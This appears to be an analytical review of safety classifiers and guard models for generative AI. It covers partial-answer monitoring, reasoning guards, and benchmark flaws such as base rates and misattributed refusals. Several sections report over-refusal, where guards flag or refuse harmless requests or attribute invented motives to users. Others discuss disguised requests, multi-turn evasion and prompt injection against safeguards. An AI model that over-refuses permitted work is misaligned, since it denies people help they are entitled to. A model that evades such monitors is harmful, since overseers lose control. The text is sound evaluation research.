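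OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. According to the announcement, people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. At that scale, even a low failure rate can produce many unsafe pictures. If users sent one prompt as difficult as those in the tests for every 10,000 images made, that would be 400,000 such prompts a week. At Sunburst's rate of 1.09%, about 4,400 of them would produce an unsafe picture. The real number could be far higher or lower, because OpenAI doesn't report how often people send such prompts.

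### Waiting for the beginning of the answer

A service can let the model start generating, then stop it if the output turns harmful, rather than judging the prompt alone or waiting for the finished output. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence the first part of a text answer provides.

A prompt that asks for something harmful is different from an interaction in which the model complies. Someone might ask how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. If one model declines and offers help with the user's own network while another starts to list instructions, the same prompt has led to one safe interaction and one harmful one.

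The researchers gave the same 6,000 prompts to each of seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 answers, its labels matched one human annotator's 95.4% of the time and another's 92.6% of the time. The researchers removed 56 answers that had no clear label. Of the 41,944 that remained, only 1,535 (3.7%) were labelled harmful.

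The prompt labels matched the answer labels in 50.5% of cases, mostly because models responded safely to prompts labelled malicious. This mismatch overstates how often harmful requests get safe answers, because 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious came from two collections where the label means "prompt injection". A prompt injection is an attempt to override a model's instructions, and it need not ask for anything dangerous. The other 520 prompts came from a collection of plainly harmful requests.

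The differences between models are harder to dismiss. 509 of the prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven, and 159 drew one from exactly one model.

This limits any classifier that gives a prompt the same label whichever model answers. A classifier that flagged exactly the 509 prompts that can lead to harm would flag about 3,563 interactions across seven models. Of these, 1,535 were harmful, so its precision would be 43%. It could reach 100% precision by flagging only the 18 prompts on which every model failed, but its recall would then be about 8%. An operator with a single model could do better by training the classifier on that model's failures.

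Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with full answers, then tested them with and without the answer. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.04 for random guessing here:

| Classifier | Area, prompt only | Area, prompt and full answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
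| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |

Given only the prompt, four of the classifiers caught between 59% and 67% of harmful interactions, but more than half of what they flagged was safe. Llama Guard 3 was almost useless in this setting, though it was clearly the best classifier when it was also given the answer. The researchers suggest that it relies more on the answer because its developers built it to judge both inputs and outputs.

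The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt checks because all five classifiers were trained with the answer present. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but the researchers didn't train one.

The classifiers then received the answer in cumulative steps of 10%. With the first 30%, they reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score. Four made most of their gain with the first 10%. Llama Guard 3 rose from about 0.05 with no answer to 0.78 with 30% of it and 0.885 with all of it. That makes sense for text, since a model usually declines or starts to comply in its opening words.

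Training monitors to judge partial answers may allow even earlier decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite a monitor that Li and colleagues trained on 29,000 examples with labels for individual tokens. It achieved a macro F1 of at least 0.95 after processing an average of about 18% of the answer.

If the classifier stops an answer early, the user may already have read some harmful text. The service can hold back the opening words until the first check, which causes a short delay. It can also still block prompts outright in the most serious categories. An early check would miss harm that comes late in an answer. The researchers tested fixed portions of answers and never ran a complete system, so the study doesn't measure how much harmful text would reach users or how many good answers the system would interrupt.

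Image generators offer a similar opportunity, and Yang, Shi and colleagues used it by attaching a classifier to a generator's predicted noise. Their method needs a diffusion model, so it wouldn't work directly on a generator like GPT-4o's.

### Limits of checking the finished output

Waiting for the output removes the need to predict what the model will make. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports high recall at this stage, along with the rate of false alarms that the image cards lack. OpenAI generated videos from thousands of adversarial prompts, using a version of the model that tries to fulfil every request. The safeguards then examined video frames, captions and audio transcripts:

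| Category | Unsafe videos caught | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Self-harm has both the highest recall and the most false alarms, as a deliberately strict threshold would produce. The false-alarm rates may be higher than in ordinary use because the prompts came from people probing the system's limits. The card has no corresponding figures for the check on prompts, so it is unclear how many of these videos the service could have blocked before generating them.

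Live video leaves less time for an output check. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, September 2026) describes how the video company Runway plans to screen a video while the user is watching it. The system checks the user's input, examines frames during the stream in under half a second and stops the stream if it finds a problem. A final check covers the whole video before anyone can download or share it, to catch harm that no single frame shows. The user has already seen the live stream by then, so this check can prevent sharing but not viewing.

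An output classifier can also do worse on generated pictures than its scores on photographs suggest. UnsafeBench, a public test that includes both, found that real and generated images differ enough to lower classifiers' accuracy. This matters for services that let users upload and edit photographs, since the same classifier may have to judge both kinds of image. For the same reason, a developer should retest the classifier when the generator changes.

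Some pictures are dangerous because of the information in them. An expert on biological weapons examined infographics from Images 2.0 for OpenAI and found that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful work. OpenAI added a policy for such images and tested its monitor on 772 of them. OpenAI reports that recall and precision were comparable to its text safeguards but doesn't give the numbers. To catch this kind of harm, a classifier has to read the labels in the picture and judge what they would enable someone to do.

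Even a perfect description of the output may not be enough to judge whether it is harmful. OpenAI acknowledges in its Sora 2 system card that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. A realistic clip of a flooded street could be used to illustrate a lesson or start a false rumour. OpenAI therefore adds visible watermarks and metadata that identify clips as AI-made. These can help viewers recognize a fake later, but they don't reveal what the creator intended.

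### Intent spread over several turns

A user can also reach a harmful result through a series of ordinary requests. For example, someone might turn a colleague into a clown by asking for a portrait, then a slightly redder nose, then larger shoes. The last message, "make them bigger", means almost nothing alone. A service that scores each message separately and acts on the highest score can miss the harm, just as a classifier that scores text and images separately can miss harm that comes from their combination.

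In image editing, the picture shows some of the history. If the generator receives the latest portrait and the new instruction, a joint check like the one in Images 2.5 can in principle detect that the edit completes a clown costume. It would still need the earlier messages to identify the man as a colleague. Checking the beginning of each answer wouldn't help much either if every answer is acceptable on its own.

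Checking the whole conversation gives a classifier the missing context, but repeated checks give it more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless message independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 messages would have at least one. Earlier messages can also make a request less suspicious, as when a user explains that the colleague asked for a clown picture for his own birthday party.

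A review after the fact can use more evidence than a check that has to decide within a second. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated analysis of conversations with human review, and sometimes suspends accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. The review includes signals from the image monitor, so it can connect pictures with the discussion around them. However, it may happen too late to block the pictures that revealed the pattern.

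Published tests of image safeguards mostly don't address this problem. The rates for ChatGPT's image generator are based on individual prompts, and Mishra and colleagues also used only single messages. For text, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists separate evaluations for attempts to defeat safeguards over several turns and for mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users. These evaluations assess the chatbot models, so a low failure rate could come from a model that tracks a conversation well, even if a separate check on each prompt would have missed the user's aim.

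## Does reasoning about intent help, and what does it cost?

Reasoning guards can catch much more combined harm than the general-purpose models they build on, but some also flag far more harmless requests. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73% of the cases in one test of combined harm, while its base model caught 29%. The guard also passed only 74% of ordinary requests, compared with 95% for the base model. On text alone, some guard models that give only a label do about as well as those that reason first.

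### From clues to a label

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkingGuard*, give the example of a user who wants to get rid of flying insects and sends a picture of a kitchen. The picture shows an alcohol-based insecticide and an open flame. Their reasoning guard works through five steps:

1. It summarizes what the user wants, which is to remove the insects.
2. It lists the objects that matter, here the insecticide and the flame.
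3. It describes them, noting that the spray is flammable and the flame is lit.
4. It works out how they relate: spraying near the flame could start a fire.
5. It gives a verdict and a category of harm.

Other guard models also compare the likely purpose with a written policy before they give the label, so the label can reflect the whole analysis. A guard model that gives only a label has to relate the spray to the flame in a single pass through the network.

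The written analysis may not be the basis for the label, though. A model can settle on a verdict early and then write an analysis to match, and the usual training data may encourage this. Zhu and colleagues created training data for GuardReasoner-Omni by giving larger models the correct labels and telling them to write reasoning that supports each label without mentioning that they knew it. For harmful cases, they also told the models to find as many harmful elements as possible. In one set-up, Ferrao and colleagues likewise gave a teacher model the human label and had it infer an intent and justify the label. A guard model trained on such examples learns to write a purpose that fits a verdict, and in training that verdict was always the label supplied with the data.

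To prevent this, ThinkingGuard scores each step separately for accuracy, logic and agreement with the picture. It also includes 2,800 harmful text-image pairs, each with a harmless version. The harmless version keeps the request and the main object but replaces whatever makes them dangerous, so the kitchen would still contain the insecticide but not the flame. A guard model that flags every insecticide would get half of these cases wrong.

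### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a pair of reasoning guards that anyone can download. They accept only text. The operator supplies a policy and chooses how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the general-purpose gpt-oss models they come from, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, a guard model that OpenAI uses internally:

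| Model | All policies labelled correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because the model receives several policies at once, and OpenAI counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under every one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each policy.

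The gpt-oss models also reason before they answer, so the gain from 32.5% to 46.3% comes from training them to apply policies. The table doesn't show how a guard model without reasoning would perform.

OpenAI also cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on more complex risks, and that reasoning takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases it also lets the service respond while Safety Reasoner is still working, and steps in if the content turns out to be unsafe.

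The first of these savings could undo much of the benefit for implied intent. Suppose a fast classifier forwards 30% of prompts with implied intent and the reasoning guard catches 90% of those. The system then catches 27% overall, and even a perfect reasoning guard would catch only 30%.

OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. Operators can use this reasoning to look for mistakes, but shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model chose a label.

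### Does the analysis itself help?

The best test would compare two guard models that differ only in whether they write an analysis, but such tests are rare. Leaving out the analysis lowered ShieldVLM's score on implied harm by less than one percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison for GuardReasoner-Omni. They trained it on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, then on cases where its repeated answers disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 86.4 across 24 sets of prompts, compared with 62.8 for the larger Qwen3-Omni. On text, the smaller version of GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 83.8, higher than the larger one. But Qwen3Guard, which gives only a label, scored up to 84.3.

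GuardReasoner-Omni's lead on images was much larger, at 92.4 against 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier reasoning guard. Almost half of the image test comes from SPA-VL, a dataset that Zhu and colleagues also used for training. On that part, the new model scored 99.6 and the older one 77.4. On another set, VLGuard, the new model did slightly worse than the older one. Both models reason, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of reasoning.

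*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two label-only guard models of 2 billion parameters with a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard. On text prompts, the label-only models averaged 78.0 and 77.8, and the reasoning guard averaged 78.7. The gap was wider on images. On a set of harmful images, the label-only score was 65.5 and the reasoning guard's was 70.9. On SPA-VL, the scores were 82.4 and 86.5. The models also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

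A guard model can also learn from reasoning during training without writing it out when deployed. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model that learned to identify the user's intent first, then the kind of risk, then the safety level, but outputs only its labels when deployed. Its average F1 on ten sets of prompts was 0.886, compared with 0.852 for Qwen3Guard.

The largest gain on combined harm came from training examples. CrossGuard, despite its makers' description of it as "intent-aware", writes no analysis and simply labels a pair of text and image safe or unsafe. Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, tested it on SIUO, a set of 167 prompts in which safe text and a safe picture combine into something harmful. It missed 5.4%, or nine prompts. A version trained without the researchers' generated examples of combined harm missed 60.3%. They also report that Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 89.8%.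 (Their table has 50.4% in the SIUO column, but only 89.8% corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 167.)

GuardReasoner-Omni, which writes out its reasoning, was also tested on SIUO and caught 73% of the prompts. CrossGuard, which outputs only a label, missed far fewer. The two studies used different set-ups, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that written reasoning is necessary. CrossGuard's false-alarm rate is less certain. In its developers' tests, it allowed most ordinary questions about pictures, but those are easier to judge than harmless prompts that look suspicious.

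### Inferring intent before answering

Some systems use the inferred intent to steer the answer and don't block anything. Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *SIA*, have a model describe the picture in words, infer the user's intent from five worked examples, and then answer with that inference in view. This needs no training. They tested three models on SIUO, with and without reasons in the worked examples:

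| Model | Safe answers, ordinary prompt | Safe answers, intent without reasons | Safe answers, intent with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 19.3% | 41.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 56.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

The reasons helped two models and slightly hurt the third. Adding only a written description of the picture, with no inferred intent, produced between 41% and 60% of the total gain, perhaps because the models' safety training works more reliably on words than on pictures. The final instruction also required the model to leave out risky content, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

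The cost in usefulness varied too. LLaVA's score for effective answers fell from 92.2 to 77.8, Mistral's hardly changed and Gemma's rose.

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) describes VALOR, a system for image generators. It checks a prompt against a word list, then compares the prompt's embedding with those of unsafe phrases. It also flags a prompt if its embedding is close enough to those of two harmless things that clash, such as a solemn place and an unsuitable act.

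VALOR's "intention" check is a grammatical rule that looks for a negation or ban attached to something unsafe, as in "naked running is forbidden". It exists because an image generator may ignore the ban and draw a naked runner, even though the user in that example has no harmful aim. When any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, and the system also checks the finished picture.

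Rewriting prompts about clashes of this kind raised the share of safe Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures from 84.9% to 96.1%. Of the checks the researchers removed one at a time, the check on unsafe phrases mattered most. Without it, the share of unsafe prompts missed rose from 11.2% to 16.6%. They didn't try removing the intention check, so its contribution is unknown.

### The cost in time

GuardReasoner-Omni writes about 177 tokens before each verdict. At 100 tokens per second, that would add almost two seconds to every request. An earlier version wrote about 280, and Zhu and colleagues shortened its analyses with a reward that depends on length. The model labels both a prompt and a response and earns half a point for each correct label. If both are correct and the output has more than 250 tokens, the reward becomes

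reward = 1 − 0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250)

where L is the number of tokens and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as L grows. An output of 500 tokens earns 0.70. Even an extremely long one earns about 0.6 if both labels are right, more than the 0.5 for a short output with one mistake. The model therefore has a reason to be brief but no reason to sacrifice a correct label for brevity. Its accuracy didn't fall.

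*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains a guard model on written explanations, then gradually replaces them with a fixed number of internal steps. This limits the delay, but human reviewers no longer have an analysis to read.

VALOR adds 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. That is a small delay for a generator that takes 35 seconds per picture, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 1.8 seconds, so the slowest rewriting model more than doubled the total time per picture.

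### When the inferred purpose isn't there

A model that infers intent may wrongly attribute a hidden purpose to an innocent request. One of the five worked examples in SIA pairs an image of a political rally with a question about what the signs on the left say. The inferred intent is to work out people's politics or stir up criticism of them. Someone who couldn't read the signs would ask the same question.

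In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (September 2026) measured how guesses about a user's intent affect a model's answers. They used existing notes on users' intentions from the dataset behind Meerkat-VL, a system that trains a model to check its own perception of a picture and sample several answers to each prompt. They found that some notes gave motives that neither the text nor the picture supported, and that others assumed harm when an innocent explanation was plausible.

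They then wrote new notes that list the visible evidence, what remains uncertain and which harmless explanations are possible. The new notes leave out unsupported motives, safety labels and instructions to refuse. Deng and colleagues gave the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, each kind of note in turn:

| Notes given to the model | Answers that open with a refusal | Answers both safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|
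| None | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Existing notes on intent | 45.0% | 11.7% |
| Notes tied to evidence | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Notes tied to evidence, but from another prompt | 17.1% | 23.3% |

The last row shows that safety-related text alone doesn't help. The notes have to match the prompt.

These rates come from small samples. There were 300 prompts, but the success rates are consistent with a group of 60 and the refusal rates with a group of 240. If those are the group sizes, the model answered 15 of the 60 prompts safely and helpfully without notes, 7 with the existing notes and 25 with the new ones.

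A larger experiment had similar results. The researchers trained the model on answers shaped by each kind of note, then tested it without notes. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with pictures that look risky, training with the new notes raised the rate of safe and helpful answers from 29.3% to 37.0%, while training with the existing notes lowered it to 12.6%. On prompts with combined harm, training with the new notes raised the rate from 43.9% to 53.5%.

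Deng and colleagues tested a model that answers users and had another AI model grade the answers. But a reasoning guard writes a note about intent before labeling, so an invented motive could easily cause a false alarm there too.

### Safety, usefulness and reliability together

Omni-UBench, from October 2026, tests whether guard models pay for their safety with false alarms. Wang and colleagues combined about 184,000 examples from 37 datasets and gave 15 models three scores. Safety covers harmful prompts, including attacks. Usefulness (the paper's "utility") is the share of ordinary requests that the model passes. Reliability covers two traps: harmless prompts whose wording resembles known attacks, and prompts in which a blank image, silence or filler text replaces the original content. The overall score is

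balance = (safety × usefulness × reliability)^(1/3)

A low score pulls this kind of average down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 give 62 instead of 70.

Two reasoning guards in the test, GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard, build on the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter versions, with MiMo-V2.5, a much larger general-purpose model that had the highest balance. The first two balance scores follow from the published parts:

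| Model | SIUO prompts caught | Ordinary requests passed | Harmless images with attack-like wording flagged | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29% | 94.8% | 45% | 79.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73% | 73.5% | 74% | 77.7 |
| OmniGuard | 8% | 97.0% | 3% | 86.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 98.5% | 25% | 91.9 |

GuardReasoner-Omni catches far more combined harm than the model it builds on, but its balance is slightly lower. It flagged only 1% of ordinary text questions, but 21% of those with images, 37% of spoken ones and 47% of those with video. OmniGuard, which also reasons, rarely flags harmless requests but misses almost all of the SIUO examples. So how developers train a reasoning guard matters at least as much as whether it reasons.

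Training a guard model can also cause false alarms when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni as a guard model on their own data, its safety score on attacks rose by 21 points, but its reliability fell by 12. In a different study, the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about a third of harmless image sets.

Reasoning had its best result on the blank inputs. GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard flagged at most 2% of them, while Qwen2.5-Omni flagged 68% of the prompts with a blank image. MultiGuard, a small classifier by Verma and colleagues that uses a larger model's internal vectors, flagged between 55% and 90%, depending on the format. MultiGuard may therefore have flagged some harmful prompts for reasons that had little to do with the harm.

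### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

XSTest, from 2024, and OR-Bench, from 2025, are public tests built around harmless prompts that sound harmful. Such a prompt might ask how to kill weeds or shoot a portrait. Both tests also include some harmful prompts, so that a model can't do well by passing everything. Zhu and colleagues report F1 scores on both for many text classifiers, including these:

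| Guard model | Writes an analysis | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 8B | On request | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | No | 94.7 | 99.6 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | No | 90.7 | 99.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Yes | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | No | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning 4B | Yes | 83.1 | 99.7 |

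On XSTest, reasoning guards appear near both the top and the bottom. F1 alone doesn't reveal how many harmless prompts each model flagged.

The OR-Bench scores probably say nothing about false alarms. Zhu and colleagues used 655 prompts from it. If all of them were harmful, a model that missed k prompts would have

F1 = 2 × (655 − k) / (1310 − k)

Ten misses give a score of 99.23, which matches GuardReasoner-Omni's score before rounding, and every other OR-Bench score in the table also fits a whole number of misses. The researchers therefore seem to have used only the harmful part of OR-Bench. If so, a score of 99 would show that a model catches openly harmful prompts, but not whether it lets harmless ones through.

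### Block, answer or ask?

If a prompt could be innocent or harmful, a service can block it, answer it safely or ask the user what they mean. Developers disagree about which is best.

Blocking is simple and fast, and it doesn't depend on the main model detecting the danger. This matters because the three models in the SIA study gave safe answers to less than a third of SIUO prompts without help. Blocking also suits severe risks, where one harmful user in a million may be too many. CrossGuard takes this approach and refuses a harmful pair of text and image before the main model receives it.

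Blocking every doubtful prompt can cause many false alarms. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and its strict setting blocks those prompts while its loose setting passes them. On HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful prompts, the strict setting caught the seven that the loose one missed. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, F1 was 81.4 with the loose setting and 64.1 with the strict one. Blocking more prompts can't reduce recall, so the drop must come from false alarms.

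Deng and colleagues argue for answering safely. A good answer can help with the innocent version of a request, state when it applies, and leave out anything that would only help someone do harm. OpenAI's training for safe completions follows similar reasoning. VALOR takes a comparable approach to pictures, though a user whose prompt it rewrites may get a picture they didn't want.

The insecticide example strongly supports this view. The user means no harm but is about to do something dangerous, and a refusal would leave them with the spray and the flame but no warning. Many tests of "implicit risk" mix such accidents with malicious requests, and a guard model that can only block treats both the same way.

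Asking the user is most useful when one missing fact would determine whether a request is harmful. If someone wants to paint on a wall, the service can ask whether they have permission. Asking also gives the service the user's own statement instead of a guess about intent. But a person with a harmful aim can lie, every question delays honest users, and an automated service may have nobody to ask.

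The published scores measure different behaviour, so they can't settle the dispute. The attack success rate in the CrossGuard study counts only harmful prompts that get through, so a guard model that blocked everything would have a perfect score. Deng and colleagues' main measure requires an answer to be helpful as well as safe, so a bare refusal fails even if the user meant harm. Neither study tested clarifying questions as a separate option.

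## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Published scores can help an operator compare classifiers on the same test, but they poorly predict how a classifier will perform in service. Some scores, including Reflex-Guard's, fail simple arithmetic checks. Even a correctly calculated score can mislead. It may count another model's refusals as the guard model's successes, be based on a far higher proportion of harmful prompts than a real service receives, or reflect the classifier's ability to detect how the test was made.

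### Who made the refusal?

When a guard model screens requests for a chatbot, either of the two can refuse a harmful one. Researchers usually publish only the total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. This is easy for anyone who runs the test. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the chatbot never receives the request, so no refusal can belong to both. The guard's share is

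share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + chatbot's refusals)

They put the text-only guard WildGuard in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests per test, in a disguised form. The guard, the models and the requests stayed the same, but the guard's share depended on what it received:

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Chatbot's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
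| None of the request, which was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row occurs only in testing, when the test program mistakenly gives the guard the plain version of a disguised request. In service, a guard never receives that version. With this mistake, the rate of harmful answers was 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard received what a user would actually send, so a reader would probably conclude that the guard was excellent. Zhang and colleagues found that some published test code makes this mistake easy, but they didn't find a published score inflated by it.

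Another test used undisguised harmful requests, each given once as text and once as an image. WildGuard blocked 100 of 100 as text and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any as images. GuardReasoner-VL, a multimodal guard, blocked 99 in each form. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text and never received the images, so they also passed all 200 harmless requests that arrived as images. A 100% miss rate would be correct for these two guards, but it would wrongly suggest that they had processed the requests.

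A system's total refusals can hide this gap between guards. With InternVL3-8B, a cautious chatbot, the system with the multimodal guard refused all 100 of the image requests, and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The multimodal guard made 99 of its system's refusals, while the text-only guard made none, so the chatbot made all 91. Pixtral-12B, a less cautious chatbot, gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests with no guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard. An operator who tested a text-only guard with InternVL3-8B and then switched to Pixtral-12B would get far more harmful answers to such requests, and the guard would not prevent them.

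Operators can't use the whole system's score to decide which guard to buy because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a system can be safe even if its guard contributes nothing. The score is still worth publishing, since users are affected by the whole system, whichever part refuses.

The guard's share can also overstate prevented harm, because the chatbot might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. When WildGuard received the disguised requests as sent, it blocked 28% to 30% of them but lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Measuring that reduction requires a run without the guard. A separate run with harmless requests is also needed, because a system can look safe by refusing nearly everything. One set-up with Google's Gemini models had the best safety score in its group but refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

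The exact shares come from one guard and two chatbots and will differ for other systems, but a repeat of the experiment gave almost the same counts. Companies can publish this kind of breakdown, as OpenAI did in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which gives separate catch rates for the prompt layer and the image layer.

### When harmful prompts are rare

The example classifier from the first section catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its precision falls sharply if harmful prompts are rarer than in that example. For 10,000 prompts, the results are:

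| | Half are harmful | 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For at least half of the flags to be correct, the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate (r/f) must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of prompts that are harmful. When 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, recall must be at least 99 times the false-alarm rate, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out in a study of tools that predict violent crime. In the example, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so the ratio is only 18. At the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about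 0.9%.

Most tests contain a far larger share of harmful cases than a service is likely to receive. Half of the cases in the MMIT and MIIT test sets, for example, are harmful. Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false alarms in relation to how common harmless cases are.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of a related kind of tool, which searches the records of AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation tested more than one share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false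 alarms for every attack it correctly flagged.

An example from finance shows how badly precision can transfer. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that tries to detect economic announcements from sudden price moves. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two lists of dates where announcements were common, but was only 18.3% on a third list, where about one date in ten had an announcement. The formula above predicted 17.7% for the third list.

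A classifier's false-alarm rate can change in a new setting, because some harmless prompts are much easier to recognize than others. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same even though precision doesn't, which is too optimistic for prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a tidy research collection. One of the detectors then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was attached to. At a false-alarm rate of 27.2%, the example classifier's precision would be about 3% if 1 prompt in 100 were harmful.

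Scores can vary just as much between sets of prompts on the same subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presents a safeguard from Anthropic, reports false alarms on 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a more difficult set. In the study of hijacked agents, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of suspicious-looking cases among the harmless ones changed.

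AUC doesn't solve the problem, because it covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt and the other 92% score lower. The AUC is 0.92, but a detector set to allow 5% false alarms catches none of the harmful prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar case, in which a detector had an AUC of 0.918 on one kind of attempt to defeat a model's safeguards but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Averaged over twelve kinds of attempt, its AUC was 0.962, and it caught 74.2% of the prompts at the 5% setting but only 17.4% at a 1% setting.

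They recommend reporting recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, along with the false-alarm rate that the same threshold produces on realistic prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also uses the 1% standard to compare detectors of prompt injection, because harmless inputs greatly outnumber harmful ones in real use. It notes that setting the threshold on the test's own harmless examples gives the detectors an advantage, since an operator has to set it in advance.

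Nobody knows exactly how rare harmful prompts are. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, reports that one classifier flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic and another 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. These figures aren't counts of real harm, since a classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 5% of messages even if none were harmful. Nearly nine-tenths of the messages the second classifier flagged were sexual, so other kinds of harm were presumably much rarer. Prompts that only imply a harmful aim could be even rarer, or they could be common but mostly unflagged.

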